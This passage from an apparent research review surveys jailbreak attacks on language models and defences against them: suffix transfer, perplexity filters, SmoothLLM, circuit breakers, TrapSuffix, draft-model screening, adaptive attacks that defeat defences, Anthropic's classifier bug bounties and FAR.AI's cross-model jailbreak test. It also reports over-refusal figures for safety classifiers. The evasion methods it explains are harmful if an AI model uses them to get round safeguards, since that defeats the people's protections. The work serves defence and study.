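The experiments point to three predictors of whether an attack carries over: how strong it is on the source model, how similar the source and target are, and how well protected the target is. The first two help predict which prompts will carry over. The target's protection has a large effect on how many do, but the AUROC doesn't account for it. An attack is most likely to carry over when the target shares a base model with the source, or when the source was trained on the target's answers.

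Attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other, which similarity alone cannot explain because it is the same in both directions. The good transfer between some dissimilar models does not refute the similarity account, because the account allows for transfer without similarity. For instance, a readable instruction might work on any model that follows instructions well. A pair of highly similar models would refute the account if attacks that are strong on one regularly failed on the other.

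The two sizes of Llama 2 are an obvious test of the similarity account, because suffixes did not carry over between them in either direction. Angell and colleagues' 20 models did not include either one. If the two models were highly similar, the account would fail for suffixes, even if it still held for handwritten jailbreaks. The test would have to use success rates, because the AUROC is undefined when no suffix succeeds on the target.

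Researchers could also test whether similarity between models makes suffixes transfer by keeping the target fixed and searching for suffixes on many source models that are equally easy to attack. If suffixes from the sources most similar to the target worked no better on it than the rest, similarity would not be the explanation.

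## Defences against optimised suffixes

Each defence against suffixes relies on a property that suffixes often have: attackers reuse them, they look like gibberish, they stop working after a few random edits, or they also work on other models. A suffix can be universal across requests without having any of these properties.

### Blocking known strings

The simplest defence is to check each message against a list of strings that have worked before. This takes almost no computation and rarely flags an innocent message. The list is more useful when suffixes are universal across requests, because blocking one suffix protects against every request that attackers could combine it with. It would not stop a suffix made for one request and used once, because that suffix would not be on the list yet.

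The list fails if attackers can keep producing new strings. Huang and colleagues found several strong suffixes among 50 searches on one model, and Rajput and colleagues' generator produced new suffixes without further search. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama 3's vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens allows over $10^{100}$ different 20-token suffixes, but this is weaker evidence because nearly all of them would do nothing.

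A blocklist of published suffixes still stops people who can only copy a suffix and can't run a search for a new one. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG by default uses about 256,000 model queries per suffix.

### Perplexity filters

A filter can also look for gibberish in general. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text $X$ with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

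$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, flagged any prompt whose perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model, exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so the filter detects unusual text rather than harmful requests.

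Because the score is an average, a long ordinary text can hide a short suffix. If 80 ordinary tokens average 3 and 20 suffix tokens average 9, the whole prompt scores only 4.2. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk's score is too high.

On five open models, the plain filter missed at most 1 percent of GCG suffixes and the windowed filter missed none. But on average the plain filter flagged 6 percent of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9 percent. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a suffix, the plain filter would flag about 630 harmless prompts for every attack. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting so many prompts untenable, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

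They also gave the attacker a chance to respond by adding perplexity to GCG's loss, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20 percent passed the windowed one, and they worked little better than no suffix. Shortening them from 20 to 10 tokens helped, with the shorter suffixes succeeding 52 percent of the time and passing the windowed filter 32 percent of the time. If success and passing the filter were independent, about 17 percent would do both. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search could not make a suffix both fluent and effective, but left open whether better search methods could.

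Readable attacks avoid the problem. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that inspect the input, makes this point and tests it on a similar filter, designed to catch statistically unusual strings. The filter's developers found that nearly 90 percent of the GCG suffixes they measured had a perplexity above 1,000, but attackers write readable prompts so that they are not unusual. The readable attack in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) succeeded on 96 to 98 percent of requests to three reasoning models, and a perplexity filter made no difference. Readable prompts were also much more effective than unreadable ones in Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, so the filter stops the kind of attack that was already weaker there.

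### Random changes to the input

Robey and colleagues found that randomly replacing 10 percent of the characters in a GCG suffix reduced its success rate to below 1 percent. A suffix that works on hundreds of requests may therefore fail if a few of its characters change.

Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes some characters throughout each one, since it has no way of knowing where a suffix might be. The model answers every copy, a judge classifies the answers, and the user receives an answer from the majority side. If each of $N$ copies fails to jailbreak the model with probability $\alpha$, the defence works with probability

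$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, an attack that survives the changes 20 percent of the time succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. But one that survives 70 percent of the time succeeds 85 percent of the time, because the vote then favours the attacker. Robey and colleagues calculate $\alpha$ by assuming that a suffix fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change, so their guarantee holds only for suffixes that behave this way.

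SmoothLLM, using more than six perturbed copies of each prompt, cut GCG's success rate from 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2 to below 1 percent on both. Even two copies cut it to 14 percent on Vicuna and 3 percent on Llama 2. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and revises readable prompts for another. PAIR's success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it fell much further on GPT-3.5.

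Gradients cannot pass through SmoothLLM's random character changes, so Robey and colleagues built a stand-in that GCG could attack. The resulting suffixes worked no better against the real defence than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is limited evidence of resistance, because the suffixes had to transfer from the stand-in to SmoothLLM.

The defence multiplies the computation needed for every message and also damages ordinary messages. With 20 copies and 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. For this reason, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes changes that preserve the message's meaning.

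Du and colleagues later tested both defences on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. Averaged over the three models, the success rates in percent were:

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35 | 5 | 4 |
| Probe (a variant of GCG) | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Transfer (a search for suffixes that carry over to other models) | 69 | 38 | 17 |
| AutoDAN (readable prompts) | 46 | 46 | 38 |
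| JSAA (a search that needs no gradients) | 85 | 85 | 51 |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM both still work against GCG, but the filter did nothing against AutoDAN or JSAA. SmoothLLM's results depended heavily on the model. It held JSAA's success rate to 3 percent on Llama 3 but only to 80 percent on Qwen. SmoothLLM also added an average of 39 seconds per prompt, compared with a tenth of a second for the filter.

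### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence meant to work whatever form the attack takes. The team, which included three people behind the 2023 suffix attack, reasoned that a model still has to compute the harmful answer after a jailbreak gets past refusal, so they trained models to disrupt that computation. Like Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence, which weakens attention contributions, this one acts inside the model.

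The training compares the new model's activations with those of the original. On a harmful text $x_h$, it minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}(x_h),\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}}(x_h))\big),$$

which reaches zero once the two activations are at right angles. On a harmless text $x_b$, it minimises the distance $\|\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}(x_b)-\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}}(x_b)\|_2$, so that ordinary behaviour stays the same. A model that already refuses harmful requests seldom enters the states that the training is meant to disrupt. The researchers therefore removed the requests from some training examples and kept only the harmful answers.

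They tested the result on HarmBench requests. For comparison, they also tested a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained specifically against GCG. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Mistral trained against GCG | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
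| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

The model trained against GCG resisted GCG best, but PAIR still succeeded against it 60 percent of the time, so the training had mostly protected it against suffixes. Circuit breakers protected against a much wider range of attacks, with almost no loss on standard tests of ability. However, they raised Llama 3's refusal rate on real users' harmless requests from 2.2 to 6.2 percent.

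Circuit breakers require a list of harms rather than a list of attacks. When the researchers trained separate models on six kinds of harm, each model was best protected against the kind it had trained on, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other kinds. Circuit breakers could therefore protect well against one kind of harm and poorly against another.

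Later tests gave very different results. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) got harmful answers to every request by optimising the input vectors without restricting them to ones that correspond to real tokens. Nobody can type such vectors into a chat window, and they caution that the finding may not carry over to realistic attacks. But it shows that the model could still produce the harmful answers.

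Text suffixes did much worse in *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which tested a suffix generator on Llama 2 with circuit breakers. With 200 suffixes per request, the generator succeeded on none of 100 test requests and on 10 of the 520 in AdvBench. It had been trained on suffixes for Llama 2 without circuit breakers, so this tested transfer. Huang and colleagues' IRIS suffixes were also found on an unprotected model, yet they did far better against circuit breakers than GCG had with full access to the defended model. A better search objective may therefore matter more than such access.

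### TrapSuffix

Du and colleagues' own defence, TrapSuffix (they have since retitled the paper *Snare*), targets the attacker's search for a working suffix, which usually proceeds by gradually lowering the loss. They chose 100 rare "trap" tokens and trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model, to steer the search towards those tokens.

They took a harmful request $q$ with a random suffix $s$, then made a second suffix $s'$ by putting trap tokens into the first. One part of the training minimises

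$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}(q,s')-\mathcal{L}(q,s)+\gamma\big),$$

which reaches zero only when the trap suffix has the lower loss by a margin of $\gamma$. To a search, the trap then looks like progress. Another part keeps the trap suffix's loss from falling so low that it becomes a real jailbreak. The training also moves trap tokens to the top of the gradient shortlist, and teaches the model to answer harmlessly, but without the usual refusal phrases, when it sees one. An attacker who only checks for "I'm sorry" will then stop too early.

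If all goes well, the search either fails or finds a suffix containing trap tokens, which the developer can recognise. Du and colleagues report that the average success rate of the five attacks in the table above fell from 53 to about 1 percent. (The abstract says "below 0.01%", but the results table gives 0.01 as a fraction.)

That figure counts a successful jailbreak as defended if its suffix contains a trap token. The models gave harmful answers in 124 of the 1,500 combinations of attack, model and request, or about 8 percent. Du and colleagues could trace 109 of these, but 91 of those came from the Transfer attack. For the other four attacks, they traced 18 of 33.

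Tracing can also produce false alarms. Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile for ordinary text, which turned out to be zero, so a single trap token is enough to mark a prompt as suspicious. Up to 20 percent of ordinary texts could therefore be flagged. If developers trace a suffix only after the model has answered, tracing cannot keep that answer from the attacker.

To test an attacker who knows about the defence, Du and colleagues banned GCG from using some or all of the trap tokens on Qwen, and in another test gave it up to 4,000 steps. GCG never succeeded in either test. However, the test with banned tokens covered 25 requests, and in a similar test with no defence, GCG succeeded on only 4 of 25. The more worrying attacker would use the Transfer attack and avoid the trap tokens. As tested, the Transfer attack got harmful answers to 91 of 300 requests, and the defence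 detected all 91 only because every suffix contained a trap token.

Suffixes found on the original models never worked on the versions with the adapter in any of the three model families, even though the adapter adds only about 16 megabytes of weights. This may be a counterexample to the idea that similar models share weaknesses, though nobody measured how similar these pairs are. The adapter's training also specifically targets the response to suffixes, so the two models could be nearly identical on ordinary text and still respond differently to suffixes.

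The result matters most to a company that adapts a public model, since attackers can search for suffixes on the original. A company with a wholly private model faces suffixes found on unrelated open models, which do not contain the traps. Du and colleagues did not test that case. They tested suffixes from the adapted models on other companies' models and found that the adapter made no consistent difference. Adding the adapter to Llama 3 reduced the success rate of its suffixes on other open models from 21 to 8 percent, but adding it to Qwen raised the rate from 10 to 14.5 percent.

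TrapSuffix at least takes few resources to run. Two existing filter models, which check prompts or answers for harmful content, also held the success rate of these attacks to about 1 percent or less, but they needed roughly a thousand times as much extra memory as TrapSuffix.

### Draft models

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models, which normally helps attackers, for defence. Before a prompt reaches the large model, a very small model writes 20 draft answers. Llama Guard 2 then checks each draft together with the prompt. If it flags more than 15 percent of the drafts as unsafe (at least four of the 20), the system rejects the prompt.

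The safeguard only works if an attack made for a large model also affects a small one. Cai and colleagues made 30,000 attack prompts on three models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and tried them on six models with at most one billion. GCG prompts transferred at rates of up to 88 percent, while AutoDAN's rates peaked at 53 percent and were mostly below 20. The safeguard can work even at low rates, because harmless prompts almost never lead to unsafe drafts, so a few unsafe drafts are enough to detect an attack.

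The safeguard proposed by Cai and colleagues may depend on transfer less than they suggest. One of their two draft models, OPT-125M, is a text predictor from 2022 without refusal training, so it might continue a harmful request even without a suffix. They compared attack prompts with harmless ones but not with plain harmful requests, which would have shown how much the attack contributed. The safeguard also counts a refusal by the draft model as a warning sign, so it can flag an attack that fails to transfer.

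With OPT-125M, the safeguard reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4 percent compared with Llama Guard 2 checking only the prompt. The reduction was 57 percent for GCG but only 8 percent for AutoDAN. Compared with Llama Guard 2 checking the large model's finished answer, the average reduction was 17.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points, so in some settings the safeguard missed more attacks than checking the answer did. However, the safeguard rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full answer could take minutes.

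The false-alarm rate was about 2 percent, the same as for Llama Guard 2 alone, compared with 12 percent for a perplexity filter. The true rate may be a little higher. An appendix reports 95 percent accuracy on harmless prompts, which means 5 percent false alarms, at a threshold of 20 percent. That threshold should produce fewer false alarms than the 15 percent threshold used in the main test.

An attacker could look for a suffix that breaks the large model but leaves the small one harmless, by minimising

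$$-\log p_{\text{large}}(y\mid q+s)+\lambda\log p_{\text{small}}(y\mid q+s),$$

where $y$ is the harmful target text. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they did not run the attack. Different tokens do hinder a search that adds up gradients. They are no obstacle to a search that only compares outputs, or to a prompt in a code that the large model can read and the small one cannot.

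### Fixed and adaptive tests

A common way to test a defence is to make attack prompts on an undefended model and then replay them on the defended one. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) contrasts this with an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and attacks the defended model directly. The replay tests whether the prompts transfer from the undefended model to the defended one. A low success rate can mean that the defence works, or only that suffixes made for the undefended model do not transfer.

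Defences can do much worse against attacks adapted to them than against standard ones. Standard GCG had a reported success rate of 0 percent against JBShield, a defence that looks for signs of harmful content and of jailbreaking in a model's activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) changed GCG's search to hide the signs of harmful content, and the attack's success rate rose to as much as 53.4 percent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that 12 recent defences all failed against attackers who adapted to them, although most had reported near-zero attack success rates when tested against fixed or weak attacks.

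A developer cannot conclude that a model is safe just because suffixes found on other models fail against it. In the 13-model test, Gemma-7B withstood the suffixes from Vicuna but not a search run directly on Gemma-7B. In TrapSuffix, suffixes that the Transfer attack found on the original models never worked on the adapted ones. Before tracing, however, the same attack run directly on the adapted models got harmful answers to nearly a third of requests.

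Attackers can also target a closed model with suffixes optimised on other companies' open models, so its developer needs to test with suffixes from many public models, especially those that share a base with the closed model or were trained on its answers. Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments suggest also testing with suffixes optimised on a copy trained to imitate the closed model, since an attacker could build one too.

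Developers of open models have fewer options. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM or a draft model. Circuit breakers and TrapSuffix change the weights or add to them, but Jain and colleagues note that an attacker with the weights can remove safety training by further fine-tuning and so does not need a suffix.

A company that runs its own model can watch for attackers testing suffixes. If only a few suffixes in a large collection transfer to the closed model, an attacker has to try many of them on it to find out which ones work. A perplexity filter that raises too many false alarms to block single messages could still pick out an account that sends thousands of strange prompts.

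## Classifiers built to stop jailbreaks that work across a whole harm domain

Most defences against suffixes detect signs of an attack, such as gibberish. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check for dangerous subject matter instead, so the same check applies to a suffix and a role-play script. Sharma and colleagues designed them to stop jailbreaks that work across a whole harm domain, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than to block every harmful answer.

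### Ten questions in a row

A novice making such a weapon needs correct answers to many questions. Suppose an attack succeeds on each one with a probability of 75 percent, FAR.AI's threshold for a domain-wide jailbreak. If the outcomes are independent, ten questions all succeed with probability

$$0.75^{10}\approx 0.056,$$

or 5.6 percent. With three tries per question, the attacker fails on a question only if all three tries fail, so the probability becomes

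$$\big(1-0.25^3\big)^{10}\approx 0.85.$$

But the attempts are probably not independent. Some questions are much harder than others. If a jailbreak works 83 percent of the time on each of nine questions and never on the tenth, the average is still 75 percent, but no number of tries will get all ten answers. Retries may also add little, because a classifier that blocks a prompt once will usually block it again. Dependence can also help the attacker. A jailbreak that works either on every question or on none would get all ten answers 75 percent of the time with one try each. The three-try calculation also assumes that the attacker can recognise a good answer, which a novice often cannot.

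A domain-wide jailbreak also saves an attacker time. In later tests, the only one found against an improved classifier took 100 hours to develop, which is two hours per question for an attacker with 50 questions. If each question required a new method that took ten hours to develop, the attacker would need 500 hours.

Sharma and colleagues made a similar calculation for a process in which every step has to work. They assumed that a step succeeds 95 percent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 percent of the time with a half-detailed one. They also assumed, based on the best participant in their bug bounty, that an attacker facing the classifiers gets fully detailed answers to 60 percent of questions and half-detailed answers to the rest. The average chance of success per step is then $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$.

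| Steps | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8 times |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |

Their own simulation gave a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps. They call the model illustrative because it again treats steps as independent and because real novices can recover from some errors by asking more questions. The model also implies that the classifiers give hardly any protection when one answer is enough.

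### From written rules to two filters

The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The one for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for each category. The developers also translate and reword these examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. The classifiers are language models trained on all these examples and a pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the rules and generate new data.

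The first version used two classifiers. One screened the prompt and also blocked attempts to set up a secret code with the model. The other estimated, after each token of the answer, the probability that the finished answer would be harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate got too high. In a test with 10,000 attacks, harmful information got out before the cut-off in about 1 percent of cases.

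### The bug bounty

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. It offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months.

An answer passed if it scored at least half as many rubric points as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, while over 30 passed on the easiest, which is direct evidence that the questions were not equally difficult.

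Anthropic paid out $95,000, but many of the successes were less useful than their scores suggested. Participants had reworded questions to sound harmless, or elicited very long answers that earned rubric points through their length.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different defences. The prompts succeeded 16 percent of the time on a model without refusal training and 14 percent on one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent.

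However, the prototype was too strict for real use. It would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, and refusing that many makes it easier to stop jailbreaks.

### Automated tests and a public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues then trained more practical classifiers for chemical weapons and tested them with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. None of the text transformations used in these prompts worked on all ten test questions. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

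The prompts in that test could not adapt to the defence, as human attackers can. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

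One of the four winners, a two-person team, had a domain-wide jailbreak. Another had a borderline one, which needed changes for some questions and, for the last question, needed parts of the answer included in the prompt. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that Anthropic did not count as universal. So an attacker can sometimes collect a full set of answers without a domain-wide jailbreak, though this takes more work. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

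The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users found.

### The second version

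Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Sharma and a largely overlapping team replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

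This made the system harder to break but increased the compute needed for screening by half. The team therefore added a smaller classifier in front, which checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10 percent of traffic, to the larger one. The first classifier can tolerate many false alarms because the exchanges it flags are checked again instead of being refused immediately.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the activations that the protected model computes anyway. At each token $t$, with activations $\mathbf{a}_t$, it estimates the probability of harm as

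$$p_t=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a}_t+b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Like the refusal direction, $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction in the model's activations, but training chooses it to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores with nearly equal weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

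The team tested four systems with new bug bounties, each with eight questions. A "high-risk" attack gets a system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and a domain-wide jailbreak gets it to answer all eight.

| System | Cost of screening (first version = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Domain-wide jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
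|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly more efficient. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The 87 percent drop in refusals reported on the same page is relative to the 0.38 percent figure from 2025. Relative to the first version in the table, the drop is about a third.

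The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced at most one high-risk attack about 12 percent of the time, and no domain-wide jailbreak about a third of the time. The bounties also differed in their questions, rewards and protected models. A zero in the table means only that no one found a jailbreak during that bounty. Expert testers outside the bounty found domain-wide jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though Sharma and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

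Disguises that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Sharma and colleagues applied two of the disguises that had worked against the first version to a hard multiple-choice science test. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. Random guessing would score 25 percent. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage.

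The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later reported an automated attack that produced domain-wide jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and both companies developed specific countermeasures. The attack took months to develop, and the researchers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many messages, because a defence that judges each exchange separately is hard to secure against the attack.

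### When one answer is enough

When Anthropic published the results of the first bounty, the software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the company had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He wrote that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

The objection is strong where a single answer could cause great harm, such as a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. It also applies to an expert who lacks only one step of a process. The case for concentrating on domain-wide jailbreaks is about novices, who need help with nearly every step. Protection against the other attackers depends on how often the classifiers stop each dangerous question, especially the questions that are hardest to answer elsewhere.

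Anthropic partly accepts this. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks includes breadth alongside three other factors: how much the attacker gains, how easily the jailbreak leads to a working attack, and how easily others could find it. Reviewers may raise the rating if a single output is severe enough, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a narrow jailbreak. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and the company shut off access for everyone. Amazon researchers had got the model to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model, and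 that applying this standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases.

A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, so the company's better argument was that this output gave attackers little they did not already have. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report on the jailbreak, called the requests ordinary defensive work in a post that Willison quoted. The researchers had asked the model to "fix this code" after it refused to review the code for security problems.

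Trying to block every narrow jailbreak also blocks or diverts many harmless requests. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. When the company first launched the model, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's constitution cut the number of questions diverted by about 85 percent, though professional work in fields such as virology still goes to the weaker model.

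According to SC Media, a public bounty on Fable 5's cyber safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but none that worked across the whole domain. Anthropic described those tasks as simpler ones with both legitimate and harmful uses. Whether the two jailbreaks matter depends on what an attacker could do with the answers, which a count of universal jailbreaks doesn't measure.

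## The 2026 test of four frontier models across five harm domains

Anthropic's bounties tested one company's safeguards, with questions it had chosen. Between late June and mid-July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tried the same attacks on flagship models from four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports hundreds of domain-wide jailbreaks on Grok and on Gemini, but none on Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol.

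### One model, one domain, 75 percent

The test covers five harm domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattack. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain. Each domain has 72 requests, so an attack has to succeed on at least 54.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues called a suffix "universal" if it worked across a mixed list of requests. Under FAR.AI's rule, an attack that works on 75 percent of the cyber requests and on nothing else counts as universal, even though that is only 15 percent of all 360 requests. An attack that works on 70 percent of the requests in every domain does not count. The rule also doesn't require an attack to transfer between models, so one that breaks Grok counts even if it has no effect on Gemini.

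Half of the requests in each domain state a harmful aim openly. The other half ask for technical details with little legitimate use and leave the aim unstated. An attack that succeeds on all 36 requests of one type must still succeed on at least 18 of the other.

The models almost always refused these requests when FAR.AI sent them without a jailbreak. With ten tries at each, Grok gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude to none.

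### Building 1,500 attacks

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document with gaps for the model to fill. The rest add an element such as a persona or a false claim of authority, convert the text into a code or an image, or ask a scripted follow-up question. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

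A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 core techniques. One experienced tester composed another 500 with the same even spread, favouring additions that tend to work and leaving out those that don't. The tester did not tailor the attacks to any model or domain.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72. This screening should reject few good attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75 percent has a 97 percent chance of passing the first round. But FAR.AI had already used 32 of the 72 requests to select the attack, so the final score is not fully held out.

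### What counted as a harmful answer

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged each answer. The answer had to comply with the request, stay on topic, and contain at least half of the harmful details in a rubric.

FAR.AI's staff checked the judge by labelling 600 answers themselves. The judge had marked 2.3 percent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. These figures reflect a recheck of every answer on which the staff and the judge disagreed, and no others, so the recheck could only improve the agreement.

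The missed successes make the 75 percent rule much stricter than it sounds. By Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, an attack with a true success rate of $\alpha$ would score, on average,

$$0.764\,\alpha+0.023\,(1-\alpha),$$

which reaches 75 percent only when $\alpha$ is about 98 percent. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, an attack that worked every time would average 67 percent and fail the test.

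That calculation assumes that the judge misses the same share of successes for every attack, which is probably wrong. Ten attacks passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3, so strong attacks may produce fuller answers that the judge recognises more easily. Still, the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high, and a zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than a zero in cyberattack, where the judge missed only 11 percent of successes.

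FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of its jailbreaks might not meet the definition in *State of Jailbreaks*, where Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting information that is both harmful and accurate. Disguises that got past Anthropic's first classifiers had sharply lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a science test. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, and argue that the gap between the models is too large for such losses to explain.

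### Random and expert attacks

The table shows how many attacks passed the 75 percent rule in at least one domain. The last column is FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks the search found.

| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert attacks | Dollars per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 |
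| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

On Grok, 77 percent of the expert's attacks succeeded, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46 and 2 percent. The expert used the same effective techniques in attack after attack, so the 385 jailbreaks on Grok do not represent 385 separate weaknesses.

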